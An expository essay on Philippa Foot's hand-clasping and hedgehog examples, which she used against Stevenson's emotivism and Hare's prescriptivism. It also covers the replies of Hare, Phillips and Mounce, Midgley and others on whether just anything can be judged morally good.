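# Philippa Foot's hand-clasping and hedgehog examples: can just anything be judged good?

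## What view of moral judgement was Foot attacking?

Philippa Foot (1920–2010) was a British moral philosopher who taught at Oxford and later at the University of California, Los Angeles. In two early papers, "Moral Arguments" (1958) and "Moral Beliefs" (1959), she argued that a person cannot count just anything as good or as a moral duty. She used deliberately odd examples: a man who thinks it his duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and people with a rule against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight. Neither the duty nor the rule has any further point.

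Foot was mainly attacking the views of Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. Stevenson (1908–1979), an American, had developed emotivism, the view that moral words express the speaker's attitudes and influence those of other people. Hare (1919–2002), who taught at Oxford as Foot did, had developed prescriptivism, the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement commits himself to a prescription for everyone in the same circumstances. Philosophers usually class both theories as non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes or prescriptions and do not state facts. Hare rejected both that label and "subjectivist". In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) argued that "objectivists" and "subjectivists" each held half of a view, with objectivists stressing the principles a father hands down and subjectivists the decisions a son has to make for himself. The labels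 are still useful for describing what he shared with Stevenson. Both held that a person can accept all the facts about an action and, without any mistake in logic, decline the moral verdict that someone else draws from them.

### Moore and the special function of value words

The dispute goes back to G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in terms of natural properties such as being pleasant or being desired. For any such property, it still makes sense to ask whether the things that have it are good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as empty as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. Moore concluded that goodness is a distinct, non-natural property.

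Stevenson kept Moore's objection to definitions of goodness but rejected the non-natural property. He wrote that unless someone could argue for non-natural qualities directly, they looked like "the invisible shadows cast by emotive meaning". Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, explained why this move revived Moore's case. On its own, the attack on definitions was always at risk of becoming the truism that goodness is not some other thing. The later writers argued that all the definitions fail because value words have a special function, which a definition in plain descriptive words leaves out. One writer identified this function as expressing feelings, another as inducing attitudes, and another as commending.

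This view leads easily to a gap between fact and value. A word's evaluative meaning, the part that commends or condemns, is taken to be separate from any description and from a speaker's criteria, the facts on which he bases his judgement that a thing is good. Foot thought the gap was less impressive than it looked. As far as she knew, nobody had explained the philosopher's special sense of "descriptive" except by contrast with "evaluative", so the theorists had not identified the two categories independently and then found that they never overlap.

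### Stevenson: reasons as causes of attitudes

Stevenson started by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. Two doctors who give different causes for an illness disagree in belief, and they cannot both be right. Friends disagree in attitude when they want to eat together but at different restaurants, since they cannot both have what they want. In *Facts and Values*, a collection of essays going back to 1937, Stevenson (1963) argued that moral disputes usually involve both kinds, and that disagreement in attitude is the dominant one.

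Stevenson's main illustration is a pay dispute in which a union representative says that wages ought to be higher and the company's representative disagrees. They may well differ over the cost of living or the firm's earnings, which ordinary inquiry can settle. If the company mentions that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this true but irrelevant. In Stevenson's view, it is irrelevant simply because it is unlikely to change anybody's attitude. The dispute also ends when the attitudes converge. If the company comes to favour paying more, nobody needs to go on arguing about living costs.

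According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson's main book, *Ethics and Language* (1944), counts as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. Whether the statement supports a moral verdict depends on whether the hearer believes it and is influenced by that belief. This leaves no room for rules of inference from facts to moral verdicts. Foot quoted the passage in which Stevenson imagines a theorist tabulating the "valid" steps from one to the other. Stevenson says the theorist could hardly be doing more than listing the facts he has resolved to accept as support, and perhaps coaxing other people into accepting them too.

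The philosopher Richard Brandt objected to Stevenson's theory with the example of a man who turns against socialised medicine because approving of it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. On the emotive theory, Brandt said, that consideration is as ethically relevant as any other. Stevenson replied that he was describing how people argue, not evaluating their reasons. To call the club irrelevant is to say that it ought not to influence the man, and Stevenson was as free as anyone to make that moral judgement. The reply is fair, and it shows that he need not have thought all reasons equally good. But his theory is still open to Foot's attack, because if "that is irrelevant" is a moral judgement, it too expresses an attitude, and the man can reject it without making any error of fact or logic.

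### Hare: principles as decisions

Hare took a good deal from emotivism, but he rejected its causal account of moral talk, which made such talk look like emotional manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought the emotivists had confused what a speaker does in saying something with what he brings about by saying it. Telling someone to shut the door, for example, differs from getting him to shut it. Hare also thought that prescriptions have a logic. "Do X and Y" entails "Do X", whether or not anybody feels moved.

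For Hare, then, a moral argument could be an ordinary syllogism. The major premise is a principle of conduct, such as "Never say what is false". The minor premise states the facts about what the person would be doing if he acted a certain way, and the conclusion tells him what to do. Hare therefore did not need Stevenson's causal links between beliefs and attitudes to explain how a moral conclusion follows.

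The principle is a moral one because of how the speaker holds it. It must be prescriptive, so that sincerely assenting to "A ought to do this" means assenting to the imperative "Let A do this". It must also be universal. Slightly adapting Kant's wording, Hare said that to ask whether I ought to do something is to ask whether I will that doing it in such circumstances should become a universal law. Facts serve as criteria for calling something good. Among people who agree about what they want from kitchen knives, "a good knife" will convey that the knife is sharp. But on Hare's theory, the evaluative meaning of "good" lies in its use to commend, so people with other standards could use it to commend something else.

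The major premise then needs support of its own. Hare thought that principles and decisions constantly shape each other. For example, a learner driver who has been taught always to signal before stopping keeps both hands on the wheel when a child runs out, and from then on his rule has an exception. On Hare's account, someone who had to justify a decision completely would describe its effects, the principles behind it and the effects of observing those principles, until he had set out a whole way of life. If the questioner still asks why he should live like that, Hare says, "We can only ask him to make up his own mind". Justification therefore rests in the end on what Hare called a decision of principle.

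He denied that this made the decision arbitrary. He thought that a person who has considered everything that could bear on the choice has made the most well-founded decision possible. Foot was unpersuaded. If one person can conclude in this way that x is good, and another can conclude from the same facts that x is bad, it is hard to see what calling either decision "well founded" adds.

### A theft, argued twice

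Suppose a shop assistant takes fifty pounds from the till, and a colleague tells him that he ought not to have done it.

In Stevenson's account, the colleague is trying to make the assistant disapprove of what he did. She points out that the owner will have to make up the loss and that the other staff will think badly of him. These count as reasons as long as she expects them to change his attitude. Suppose he believes all of this and still does not disapprove. She can look for further facts, or she can use what Stevenson called persuasion, such as tone of voice, repetition or a well-chosen epithet. If his attitude still does not change, she has failed to convince him, but she cannot show that he has reasoned badly, because no rule leads from those facts to the verdict that he acted wrongly.

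For Hare the argument has a form that she can write down:

- Stealing is wrong.
- Taking the money was stealing.
- So taking the money was wrong.

Hare wanted the minor premise to be one that people can check without evaluating anything, so "stealing" here has to mean something like taking another person's property without permission. The assistant grants that he did that and that the argument is valid, but he denies that stealing is wrong. If his colleague defends the major premise with a second syllogism (whatever makes people insecure in their possessions is wrong, and stealing does that), he can deny the new major premise too. However far back she goes, her argument starts from a principle he doesn't accept.

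On Hare's view, if the assistant says that it is all right for him to steal, he has to say the same of anyone who steals from him in similar circumstances, which most thieves would not want to do. Hare later made this his main argument. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), published after Foot's two papers, he imagined a man who wants to put his debtor in prison and who is in debt himself. The man can hardly say that creditors *ought* to imprison debtors unless he is willing to go to prison too. But Hare allowed in the same book that a "fanatic", someone so devoted to an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it, could accept the consequence and escape the argument. An assistant who sincerely says "let them steal from me" is in that position, and Hare has no further argument against him.

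### Why the view attracted people

Although the theory allows arguments about theft to end like this, it had the considerable advantage of explaining why moral judgements guide action. Stevenson said that goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", so that anyone who recognises a thing as good thereby becomes more inclined to favour it. Mahon's *Emotivism and Internalism* (2005) gives the example of a man who agrees that he ought to pay his bills, understands why, and feels no incentive to pay them. Most people would find this odd. The oddity is easy to explain if the judgement is partly an attitude or an imperative addressed to oneself. It would be hard to explain if the judgement merely reported a fact, since a person can learn a fact and remain indifferent to it.

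The theory also explained how a moral dispute can continue after both sides agree on the facts. Stevenson wrote that two people might share all their beliefs, make no logical error and overlook no evidence, yet differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. He presented this only as a logical possibility and declined to say how often it happens. Yale nevertheless denied him tenure in the 1940s, apparently because he had written that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

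Hare's version also had a moral appeal. He had spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese, including eight months of forced labour on the railway from Siam into Burma. Price (2004), in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a memoir for the British Academy, quotes a former pupil's remark that nothing outside a man supported morality in such a camp, so he could affirm his principles only by an act of will. Hare seldom spoke of those years, and the link to his philosophy is his friends' conjecture, though it fits a theory in which becoming morally adult means making one's principles one's own.

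### The two assumptions

Foot objected that philosophers would never describe any other kind of argument this way. Nobody pictures a man who listens to all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then asks why he should believe that it is round. We would want to know how he answered the evidence. She said that anyone who makes a judgement can be criticised for failing to produce evidence where it was needed, or for failing to deal with the evidence against him. Stevenson's and Hare's accounts each protect a moral disputant from both criticisms.

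She traced the safety to two assumptions, which she took up one at a time in "Moral Beliefs". The first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), is that a person may decide for himself which facts count as evidence for a value judgement, regardless of what other people count. For Stevenson he does so by being disposed to respond to some facts and not others, and for Hare by adopting a major premise. The assumption makes sense only if "good" has an evaluative meaning that doesn't limit what a speaker can apply it to.

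The second assumption is that he may refuse the judgement even on evidence that everyone else finds decisive. He might admit that a man defended his family against a fearsome attacker, and that people call this courage, yet think no better of the man for it. If he calls the man "courageous" at all, he does so in what these philosophers called an "inverted commas" sense, reporting what others would say without praising the man.

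To overturn the first assumption, Foot had to show that people cannot choose what is evidence for right and wrong, just as they cannot choose what is evidence for monetary inflation or a brain tumour. It was enough to show that some facts count in favour of a moral conclusion and others do not, whoever is speaking. She did not need to prove that facts *entail* moral conclusions, although she thought nobody had shown this to be impossible.

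Foot's opponents could still grant that English moral words carry rules of evidence but say that the rules merely reflect the moral code of English speakers, so that people with a different code would need different words. Foot replied that this assumes a formal account of morality, one that identifies a moral principle by how people hold it, whatever it is about. On such an account, if a man is for or against certain actions, brings them under universal rules, adopts the rules for himself and feels bound to urge them on others, those rules are his moral principles, even if he admits they are completely pointless.

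## What do the hand-clasping and hedgehog examples show?

Foot used the hedgehogs to attack this formal account in "Moral Arguments", published in *Mind* in October 1958. She pointed out that the account's defenders must allow some very strange rules as possible moral principles, such as a rule against running round trees left-handed or looking at hedgehogs by moonlight. The hand-clasping example comes from "Moral Beliefs", published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* for 1958–59. The two examples are easy to confuse. A University of Oxford obituary of Foot covers both papers in one paragraph without attributing the hedgehogs to either. In a later lecture, "Morality and Art", Foot herself imagined a community with pointless prohibitions on such things as clapping one's hands.

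The hand-clasping example is about what one man can think of his own action, while the hedgehog example is about what an outsider can recognise as a moral rule. Both rely on an argument that Foot first worked out for a much more ordinary word, "rude".

### The argument from "rude"

Foot granted, for the sake of argument, that evaluative words have the special function her opponents claimed for them. She argued that this did not establish their further claim that nobody could deduce an evaluation from plain facts. The conclusion of a valid argument can have features that no single premise has, so her opponents still had to show that evaluation could not first appear in the conclusion. Foot thought that "rude" was a case where it did.

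"Rude" is an evaluative word by the tests of Foot's own opponents. Someone who calls behaviour rude expresses mild disapproval, hopes to discourage it and, other things being equal, means to avoid it himself. But he can use the word only where a certain description applies. On Foot's account, behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Sometimes convention determines what indicates disrespect, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, but pushing a person out of the way is disrespectful whatever the conventions are.

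Suppose someone agrees that a piece of behaviour causes this kind of offence but denies that it is rude. Foot would ask him what sort of behaviour *would* be rude. Suppose he answers that a man is rude when he walks slowly up to a front door, and he doesn't mean that this offends anyone. Foot argued that in dropping the usual criteria for rudeness, he has also dropped the concept. He can say "I think this rude" without thinking it rude. She compared him to someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay and gives as evidence that the thing under him has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back. That person is only using the words "pile of hay", not expressing a mistaken belief about hay.

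An emotivist could answer that the meaning of "pile of hay" depends on what hay is like, while the meaning of "rude" depends on the speaker's attitude, and a speaker can take up an attitude to anything. Foot replied that this attitude includes a belief. The man might scold children for walking slowly, but he could not treat it in every way as people treat rudeness. He could not apologise for his own slow walking, for example, because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. The limit therefore applies to the attitude as well as to the word, which matters for the later examples.

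Foot allowed that a man can reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people as "polite" and "rude", in which case arguments with him about rudeness never begin. But once he accepts the question "Is this rude?", he has to accept what counts as evidence for an answer. As Foot put it, "evidence is not a sort of medicine", so he can't dismiss it on the grounds that it hasn't produced the right feeling in him.

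Woodhouse (1971), in *Conventional Morality*, a thesis on the dispute between Foot and Hare, took Foot to believe that certain factual statements entail evaluative ones. Woodhouse cited "rude" and "dangerous", which Foot discussed in "Moral Beliefs". People use "dangerous" to warn each other, but only about things that threaten some harm. The summary is accurate for "rude", but Foot was more careful about moral words. She said that the example showed there *may* be strict rules of evidence for an evaluative conclusion. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had claimed that words like "ought" and "right" have meaning only in conjunction with the principle of utility. Foot argued that her opponents had not shown he was wrong.

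Foot therefore needed a further argument that moral words have criteria too, and she relied mostly on what people can make sense of. She did not know what anyone could mean by calling something a duty without trying to show why it mattered if people failed to do it. She also thought that a man who called a character trait a virtue precisely because of the harm it did would not even be a moral eccentric, just as the man at the front door does not have strange views about rudeness.

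### Pride and the special background

In "Moral Beliefs" Foot made a similar argument about pride. This was a harder test because pride is a feeling, and it is natural to think that feelings have causes but no logical limits, so that a person could in principle feel anything about anything.

In *Is Pride a Crown of Virtue?*, Mason Bizri writes that, on Foot's account, a person can be proud of something only if he believes that it is in some sense his own and that it is some sort of achievement or advantage. Mason Bizri imagines a child who says she is proud that the neighbours have painted their house purple. A parent might start explaining what "pride" means, but would have to stop if the child said that she had talked the neighbours into it. Foot wrote that "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she made the same point with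 a man who believes that he has won a prize for the best pumpkin. If he finds out that another pumpkin won, he cannot intelligibly go on being proud of the prize.

Foot's hand-clasping example illustrates that pride needs an achievement or advantage. She imagined a man who "happens to feel proud" of having put one hand on top of the other, three times in an hour. The action is his own, but there is nothing in it to be proud of, and Foot said that whatever he felt "could not logically be pride". He could be proud of it given a special background, her term for circumstances that would make his attitude intelligible. For example, he might be recovering from a stroke, so that the movement is difficult and a step towards getting better.

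Foot considered whether something other than a man's beliefs could make his feeling pride. She rejected one candidate, an inner sensation, outright. The other was behaviour, such as smiling, walking with a jaunty air and holding something up for people to see. This is more tempting, since we often say that someone looks proud. On Mason Bizri's reading, such behaviour is good evidence of pride because people who behave like this usually believe that they have achieved something. If a man has no such belief, it may be reasonable to call him proud, but it is still incorrect.

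Foot owed this way of arguing to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argued that nobody could give a word a meaning just by attaching it to a private sensation, because there would then be no difference between using the word correctly and seeming to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* link the arguments of "Moral Beliefs" to this passage and to his remarks on pain. Similarly, the man with his hands can't make his feeling pride just by calling it that.

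Much of this influence reached Foot through Elizabeth Anscombe, her colleague at Somerville College and a pupil of Wittgenstein's. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot remembered telling Anscombe that some sentence had a mix of descriptive and evaluative meaning. Anscombe said, "Of what? What?" Until then Foot had not realised that she was free to reject the distinction.

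### Clasping one's hands as a duty

Foot argued that "good" has limits of the same kind. She thought Stevenson and Hare had made commending only "externally" related to its objects, so that a speaker could commend anything. In her view the relation is "internal", meaning that only certain sorts of object are fit for commending. Mason Bizri illustrates the difference by having Hare exclaim "What a good cactus!" over a dead cactus that he wants for a doorstop. For Foot, whether it is a good cactus depends on how it is doing as a cactus, and this one is dead, though it might still be a good doorstop.

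Foot then returned to hand-clasping as a moral example. A man believes it is his duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and he praises other people for doing it. Foot argued that we should regard this as a moral judgement, rather than part of some sort of game, only if it has a special background, specifically a connection with human good or harm.

Different versions of the case show what a background has to supply. In the first, the man has no background to offer. When someone asks him why clasping his hands matters, he says that it just does, or that people ought to do it, which only repeats his original claim. He may feel a strong compulsion to clasp his hands and be indignant with people who don't, but on Foot's view he has not yet judged that it is a duty.

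Now suppose that he has had a stroke. He can be proud of clasping his hands, because it is hard for him. The difficulty alone doesn't make it intelligible as a duty, since many hard things are nobody's duty. But suppose the exercise will give him back the use of his hands, and he has children who depend on his work. Then he can explain why it matters.

The man might instead be a healthy night watchman who clasps his hands three times an hour to signal to a colleague that all is well. If he forgets, the colleague will run out into the dark needlessly and may get hurt. This explains why he thinks clasping his hands is his duty and why he would blame another watchman for forgetting. But he has no reason to be proud of the movement, since anyone could make it. Pride and duty can therefore require different backgrounds.

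Finally, suppose he believes that the clasping keeps plague away from his village. He is wrong, but he thinks that lives depend on it, and his neighbours could argue with him in the usual way, about what causes plague. If "good" works as "pride" does, this should be enough for a moral judgement. A man can be proud of a prize he wrongly believes he has won, and he can likewise have a sincere moral belief that rests on a factual mistake. Foot's content constraint rules out a judgement that has no such point even in the speaker's own eyes.

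Foot could accept the objection that in all these versions the man no longer values hand-clasping itself, which is just a means to his recovery, his colleague's safety or the health of the village. She claimed that the bare movement gives him nothing to call good, so we should expect him to mention something else.

Foot came across a real example of an odd evaluation when she read Thomas Aquinas, who counted loquacity as a vice. She found this extraordinary and asked a pupil why it should be a vice. The pupil said that someone who is always talking doesn't have time to think. That was not Aquinas's reason, but Foot thought it was right and repeated it in a lecture. Afterwards a young man suggested that perhaps his girlfriend didn't need to think, and Foot told him that everybody does. The pupil's reason made the judgement intelligible by connecting it with something people need, and Foot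 did not think it was up to the young man to decide whether people needed it.

She said much less about what counts as human good or harm. In "Moral Arguments" she wrote that how exactly concepts like harm and benefit relate to those like duty and virtue needed "the most patient investigation". Looking back, she told Voorhoeve that at first she could only reject subjectivism and insist that moral judgement was somehow objective and had something to do with human welfare, "without sinking into utilitarianism". Taken literally, the requirement also seems too narrow. A rule against tormenting hedgehogs is surely a moral rule, but the harm it prevents is to hedgehogs.

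### The rule about moonlight

The rule against *looking* at hedgehogs by moonlight is different because it protects neither the hedgehogs nor anyone else. Foot imagined people who admit that the rule has no point but insist on it anyway, and hold it in the way the formal account requires. On that account, they have a moral principle, and perhaps a basic one "about which nothing more need be said". Foot found this "very hard to stomach".

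Foot had the followers themselves admit that the rule has no point. This matters because outsiders often fail to see the point of a foreign custom, and a defender of the formal account could otherwise say that we have missed it here. If, for example, these people believed that hedgehogs carried the souls of the dead on moonlit nights and that staring disturbed them, few observers would hesitate to call the rule moral or religious. Foot concluded that we have a moral point of view on the matter and they have a non-moral one, rather than a different moral outlook.

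The example does not refute the formal account by itself. Foot drew a consequence from the account and relied on her readers to find it absurd, but an opponent could accept the consequence and say that these people have a very silly morality. The comparison with "rude" makes this reply harder to defend. "Rude" expresses an attitude but can't be applied to just anything, so her opponent can't assume that "moral" can be applied without limits just because moral judgements express attitudes. He would have to give some reason to think that the concept of morality is, in Foot's phrase, "to be caught in this particular kind of net".

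### Three limits of different strength

People could take Foot's examples to show that there is a limit on what counts as moral, on what anyone can call a good action, or on what anyone can value at all. The third claim is much the strongest, and the examples do not support all three equally well.

The hedgehog rule supports only a limit on what counts as moral. If Foot is right, the rule is not a moral principle, but people could still care about it more than anything else, bring up their children to obey it and drive out those who break it. Nothing in the example suggests that they would be misusing any words except "moral" and related terms.

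The hand-clasper might give up the word "duty" and still say that clasping his hands is a good action. To rule this out, Foot needs a limit on "good" itself, and she supports it by comparison with pride. But the comparison has a gap, because pride requires an achievement or an advantage, and these are evaluative notions too. If the man could decide what counts as an achievement, he could declare that laying one hand on the other was one and be proud of it. Foot therefore has to hold that nobody can choose what counts as an achievement, a benefit or a harm, and in "Moral Arguments" she did say this about benefit and harm. It is very plausible in the case of the hands, since a healthy man can't turn an effortless movement into an achievement by calling it one. It is less obvious that "good action" is equally fixed in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Foot as concluding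 that nobody could regard the practice as *morally* good without a background, which is close to the weaker claim about morality.

A limit on valuing as such would have to cover wanting, liking and being in favour of something, as well as judging it good. The arguments about pride and rudeness come nearest to this because they concern attitudes, and they give good reason to think that being proud of something and thinking it rude both involve particular beliefs. But a man can like clasping his hands, or want to do it three times an hour, without believing that it is an achievement or that it does anyone any good. Foot allowed that the man at the front door might really scold slow-walking children, and she did not deny that the man who lays one hand on the other feels something. As Mason Bizri points out, she was asking what it is for a feeling to be pride, which is a question about concepts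 and not about what causes people's feelings. Her answer does not limit how much the man might enjoy the gesture, or how far he might go to be able to keep making it.

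## How did Hare and others reply?

Hare's main reply relied on this freedom to want odd things. In *Freedom and Reason* he argued that a person can logically want anything, provided we describe it in neutral terms. Worthy (1971), in *Understanding Moral Judgment*, a thesis critical of Hare, explains how this works against Foot. Some words have an evaluation built into their meaning, but a speaker can always replace them with neutral ones, so they don't limit what he can want. The man who can't be proud of clasping his hands can still want to clasp them more than he wants anything else. Hare thought that what Foot took for a conceptual absurdity was only an oddity that few people happen to have.

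### Meaning and criteria

Hare set out his case against Foot and her allies in a 1963 British Academy lecture, reprinted as *Descriptivism* (Hare, 1969). He compared philosophical mistakes to dandelions, which grow back the next year however carefully the gardener removes them. He thought the best tool for removing them was still "the old fork invented by Hume", meaning the separation of facts from values.

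Hare's reply depends on his distinction between the meaning of "good", which he located in its use to commend, and the criteria for applying it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, a summary of a book by Hare's son, reports that Foot found a rule against running round trees unintelligible, while Hare understood it and thought it mistaken. He also agreed that people call things good because they serve what are sometimes called "fundamental human needs". But he took this to be a fact about which criteria people adopt, given what they want, and not part of the meaning of "good".

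Hare had already given his best-known illustration in *The Language of Morals*. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". He finds that they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average, whereas he applies "good" to meek, gentle people who collect none. If the two words only described people, the missionary and the cannibals would not be disagreeing, because he would be calling some people meek, they would be calling others fierce, and both could be right. Hare thought that they obviously do disagree, and that they can because both sides use their word to commend people.

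Foot could accept this account of the missionary and still hold that there are limits to what can be commended. The cannibals' standards differ from his, but they are easy to understand, since people with enemies need bold and strong companions. Suppose the cannibals instead applied their word only to people who had clasped their hands three times in the past hour. The missionary would probably not translate it as "good". If he saw them praising hand-claspers as examples to children, he might decide that the word did commend, but he would also assume that hand-clasping had some importance there that he had not yet discovered. Hare needs a case, unlike that of the cannibals, in which the missionary knows there is nothing to discover and still translates the word as "morally good".

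Worthy made a related objection. Suppose someone says that everyone with brown eyes should be shot. Hare would ask whether he is willing to be shot if his own eyes are brown, and if he sincerely says yes, his principle passes the test. Worthy replied that the man would be consistent, but we still would not understand him. We understand how a theft bears on whether to punish someone, but the man has to say more before we can understand how eye colour does. Worthy accepted Hare's view that facts never entail moral verdicts, so Foot's demand for a background does not depend on rejecting that view.

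Hare's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that there are limits on what anyone can value. It does much less to show that a person can judge just anything to be a good action or a moral duty, because people can want things without judging them to be either. On those judgements, Hare and Foot agreed more than they seemed to, since both thought that people's standards reflect human needs. Hare kept needs out of the meaning of "good" partly because he wanted people from different cultures and generations to share the word, so that they could discuss which criteria to use. But that discussion could hardly get far if they agreed on nothing that counted for or against an answer.

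### The charge of winning by definition

If Foot made a connection with human good part of the concept of morality, she can seem to have won the argument by defining her opponents out of it. In *Freedom and Reason* Hare (1963) accused philosophers who tie moral judgements to a content of trying to make "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". He repeated the accusation in a 1968 review of a book by G. J. Warnock, another Oxford philosopher, who had gone further than Foot in defining morality by its subject matter. Midgley quotes the review in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*. Hare imagined Warnock's "morality" in a show-case, with a label saying that anyone who disagrees with it can't be making a moral judgement. Passers-by who care deeply about how to live might answer that they don't believe in making moral judgements.

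Foot had anticipated the charge in "Moral Arguments" and said that it begged the question. If the hedgehog rule is a moral rule, refusing to call it one does legislate against an alien morality. But her dispute with her opponents was about whether it is one.

She compared morality with etiquette. If a man invents a rule for himself when he feels like it, nobody could call it a rule of etiquette, and this isn't prejudice in favour of our own manners. Nor is it just a fact about English, since words that people applied in this private way in another language would not be words of etiquette either. Similarly, nobody can apply "legal" and "illegal" without regard to some recognised authority.

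The comparison shows that a concept can exclude some rules without favouring anyone's code, but not that morality excludes rules because of what they are about. The limit on etiquette and law concerns where the rules come from, and Foot herself pointed out that both, unlike morality, are conventional. She still had to rely on "rude" for a limit on content.

Friedrich Nietzsche was a harder case for her, because he attacked most of what his readers considered moral and wrote that he wanted to increase suffering. Foot said that if he did not count as a moralist under her criteria, the criteria were wrong and the remedy was to look for better ones. But she denied that his case counted against having criteria at all. He connected suffering with strength as opposed to weakness, and with individuality as opposed to conformity, rather than merely announcing that it should increase or defending it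 on the ground that it makes people absent-minded or puts lines on their faces. People can see why someone might think strength and individuality good, even if they believe Nietzsche was wrong about what these justify.

This answer is persuasive, but it loosens the content constraint. An outlook can be cruel and still count as a morality, so long as its defender connects it with something recognisable as a human good. Woodhouse complained that Foot never got beyond the limits that her own culture and period set on morality. Her treatment of Nietzsche is some evidence against this, since she was willing to revise her criteria to count his outlook as a morality, though she still excluded rules with no defence at all.

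Hare's passers-by can give up the word "moral" and go on living by whatever principles they like, and Foot's claim about the concept of morality does not by itself prevent this. Midgley thought they were rather odd if they really meant that they don't believe in making judgements about human happiness. To her they sounded more like people who object to conventional judgements.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

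Someone might accept that moral judgements must concern benefit and harm but say that each person decides for himself what these are. This would undo Foot's arguments about both "good action" and "moral", since a man could declare unclasped hands harmful.

Foot answered with Hare's example of a man who thinks that torturing people is morally permissible. In Hare's description, the argument ends once the man has said that torture is permissible and his opponent has said that it isn't. Foot asked how the man had answered the objection that torture does harm. He might say that pain is good for people in the long run, but then he has to show what the benefits are, and he can't choose what counts as a benefit any more than he can choose what counts as harm. Or he might say that he counts only harm to himself. In that case, Foot said, he has left the moral discussion and should have told the others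 so. She compared him to someone who recommends a plan to a group as the best one and later explains that he was thinking only of his own advantage.

He could also admit that torture harms its victims but argue that it is justified as a way of getting confessions from enemies of the state, an option Foot mentioned only to set aside. He would then be giving harm less weight than his opponent does, not inventing his own notion of it, and Foot's rules of evidence do not determine how much weight harm should have. Her answer does show that nobody can make torture harmless, or leaving one's hands unclasped harmful, just by deciding that it is. That is enough to defend her claim about "good action" in the hand-clasping case, but not to settle the argument about confessions.

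### Do people agree about human good?

Other critics of Foot did not support Hare's theory. In *On Morality's having a Point* (1965), D. Z. Phillips and H. O. Mounce, two philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, opposed the increasingly popular idea that people need the virtues as a plant needs water. On that view, a man ought to be honest in the same sense that someone ought to water the plant. Phillips and Mounce traced the idea to Anscombe and cited Foot's papers in connection with it.

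They imagined a scientific rationalist and a Roman Catholic housewife arguing about birth control. The rationalist points out that having many children may injure or kill the mother and leave the family poor. The housewife agrees that children should have the good things of life, but thinks they should first be allowed to enter the world. She cares most about the honour of motherhood, the creation of new life and submission to the will of God. More facts about health or income will not make the two agree. Nor can they settle the question by asking which policy does more for human good, because they disagree about what human good is.

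The example is a serious problem for the view that human good is a neutral test of moral opinions. If Foot counts submission to God's will as part of human good, she is already relying on the housewife's moral outlook, but if she leaves it out, she seems to side with the rationalist.

Her best answer is that the two still agree about a good deal. The housewife does not deny that it is bad for a mother to die, and the rationalist can see that a child's life may be a good thing. Neither could support their position by mentioning hedgehogs. Foot doesn't need a complete list or ranking of benefits and harms, only some that people can recognise whatever their moral views. Injury, hunger and early death are good candidates. She ended "Moral Arguments" by saying that moral arguments break down more often than philosophers tend to think, because one person can't see what the other is getting at,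 as in literary criticism, where much depends on experience and imagination. The argument about birth control could well fail in this way.

The housewife can also describe what makes her activity meaningful. In *The Concept of Morality*, a 1970 doctoral thesis, McCarney argued that part of morality consists in seeing an activity as meaningful for reasons internal to it, which may make little sense to outsiders. He called this "moral understanding" and thought that it had no fixed content, unlike judging actions right or wrong. He admitted that, to an unsympathetic critic, someone who gives internal reasons can seem to be saying only that one does what one does. That criticism would be unfair to the housewife, because motherhood involves a great many things that she can describe and that a patient listener might come to appreciate. A man who lays one hand on the other and sees no further point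 in it has nothing like this to describe.

### Midgley on seriousness

Midgley thought that both Hare and Warnock had oversimplified the word "moral". She took her own suggestion from Foot, who had named seriousness, alongside human good and harm, as a mark of the moral in a 1952 paper. In a 1954 paper, Foot observed that avoiding the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even for someone who always did so and expected the same of other people.

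Midgley proposed that "moral" is "simply the superlative of serious". She calls a matter serious if it deeply affects a person's central purposes. A sudden violent toothache that never returns is not serious, but a sore toe may be very serious for a dancer. Her definition therefore includes moral problems that a narrow focus on other people's welfare would leave out. She thinks a musician who has to choose between his work and his family has a moral problem, because deciding how much music matters in a whole life is itself moral thinking.

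Midgley argued that seriousness is more than strong feeling, so followers of the hedgehog rule would not make it serious just by being in earnest about it. She imagined someone telling us that a spider's behaviour is serious for a certain man. We would understand if the man were an entomologist, worshipped spiders, or were Robert the Bruce, the Scottish king who, in legend, took heart from watching one. Without some such explanation, she held, the claim is "simply unintelligible", because what is serious has to connect with what is naturally important for human beings. Choosing not to care about total solitude or paralysis would also need a special explanation.

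This is Foot's special background, but more things can supply it. It also helps make sense of Nietzsche, whom Warnock was inclined to describe as giving up morality altogether. Midgley thought that Nietzsche was plainly still arguing about how to live, and that he appealed to courage and honesty, which his readers already honoured. But the addition does not change Foot's claim about valuing. Midgley thought that an unintelligible choice was no choice at all, yet the man watching his spider may keep watching it even if no one understands why.

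### How much choice Foot allowed

In "Morality and Art" (1972), Foot still rejected the view that a man can choose his ultimate moral principles as long as he is general and consistent. On that view, she said, we might have to recognise as a moral system an "entirely pointless set of prohibitions or taboos" on things like clapping one's hands, even if the community did not think of clapping as harmful, aggressive, treacherous or cowardly. She thought a moral system has to aim at removing particular dangers and securing certain benefits.

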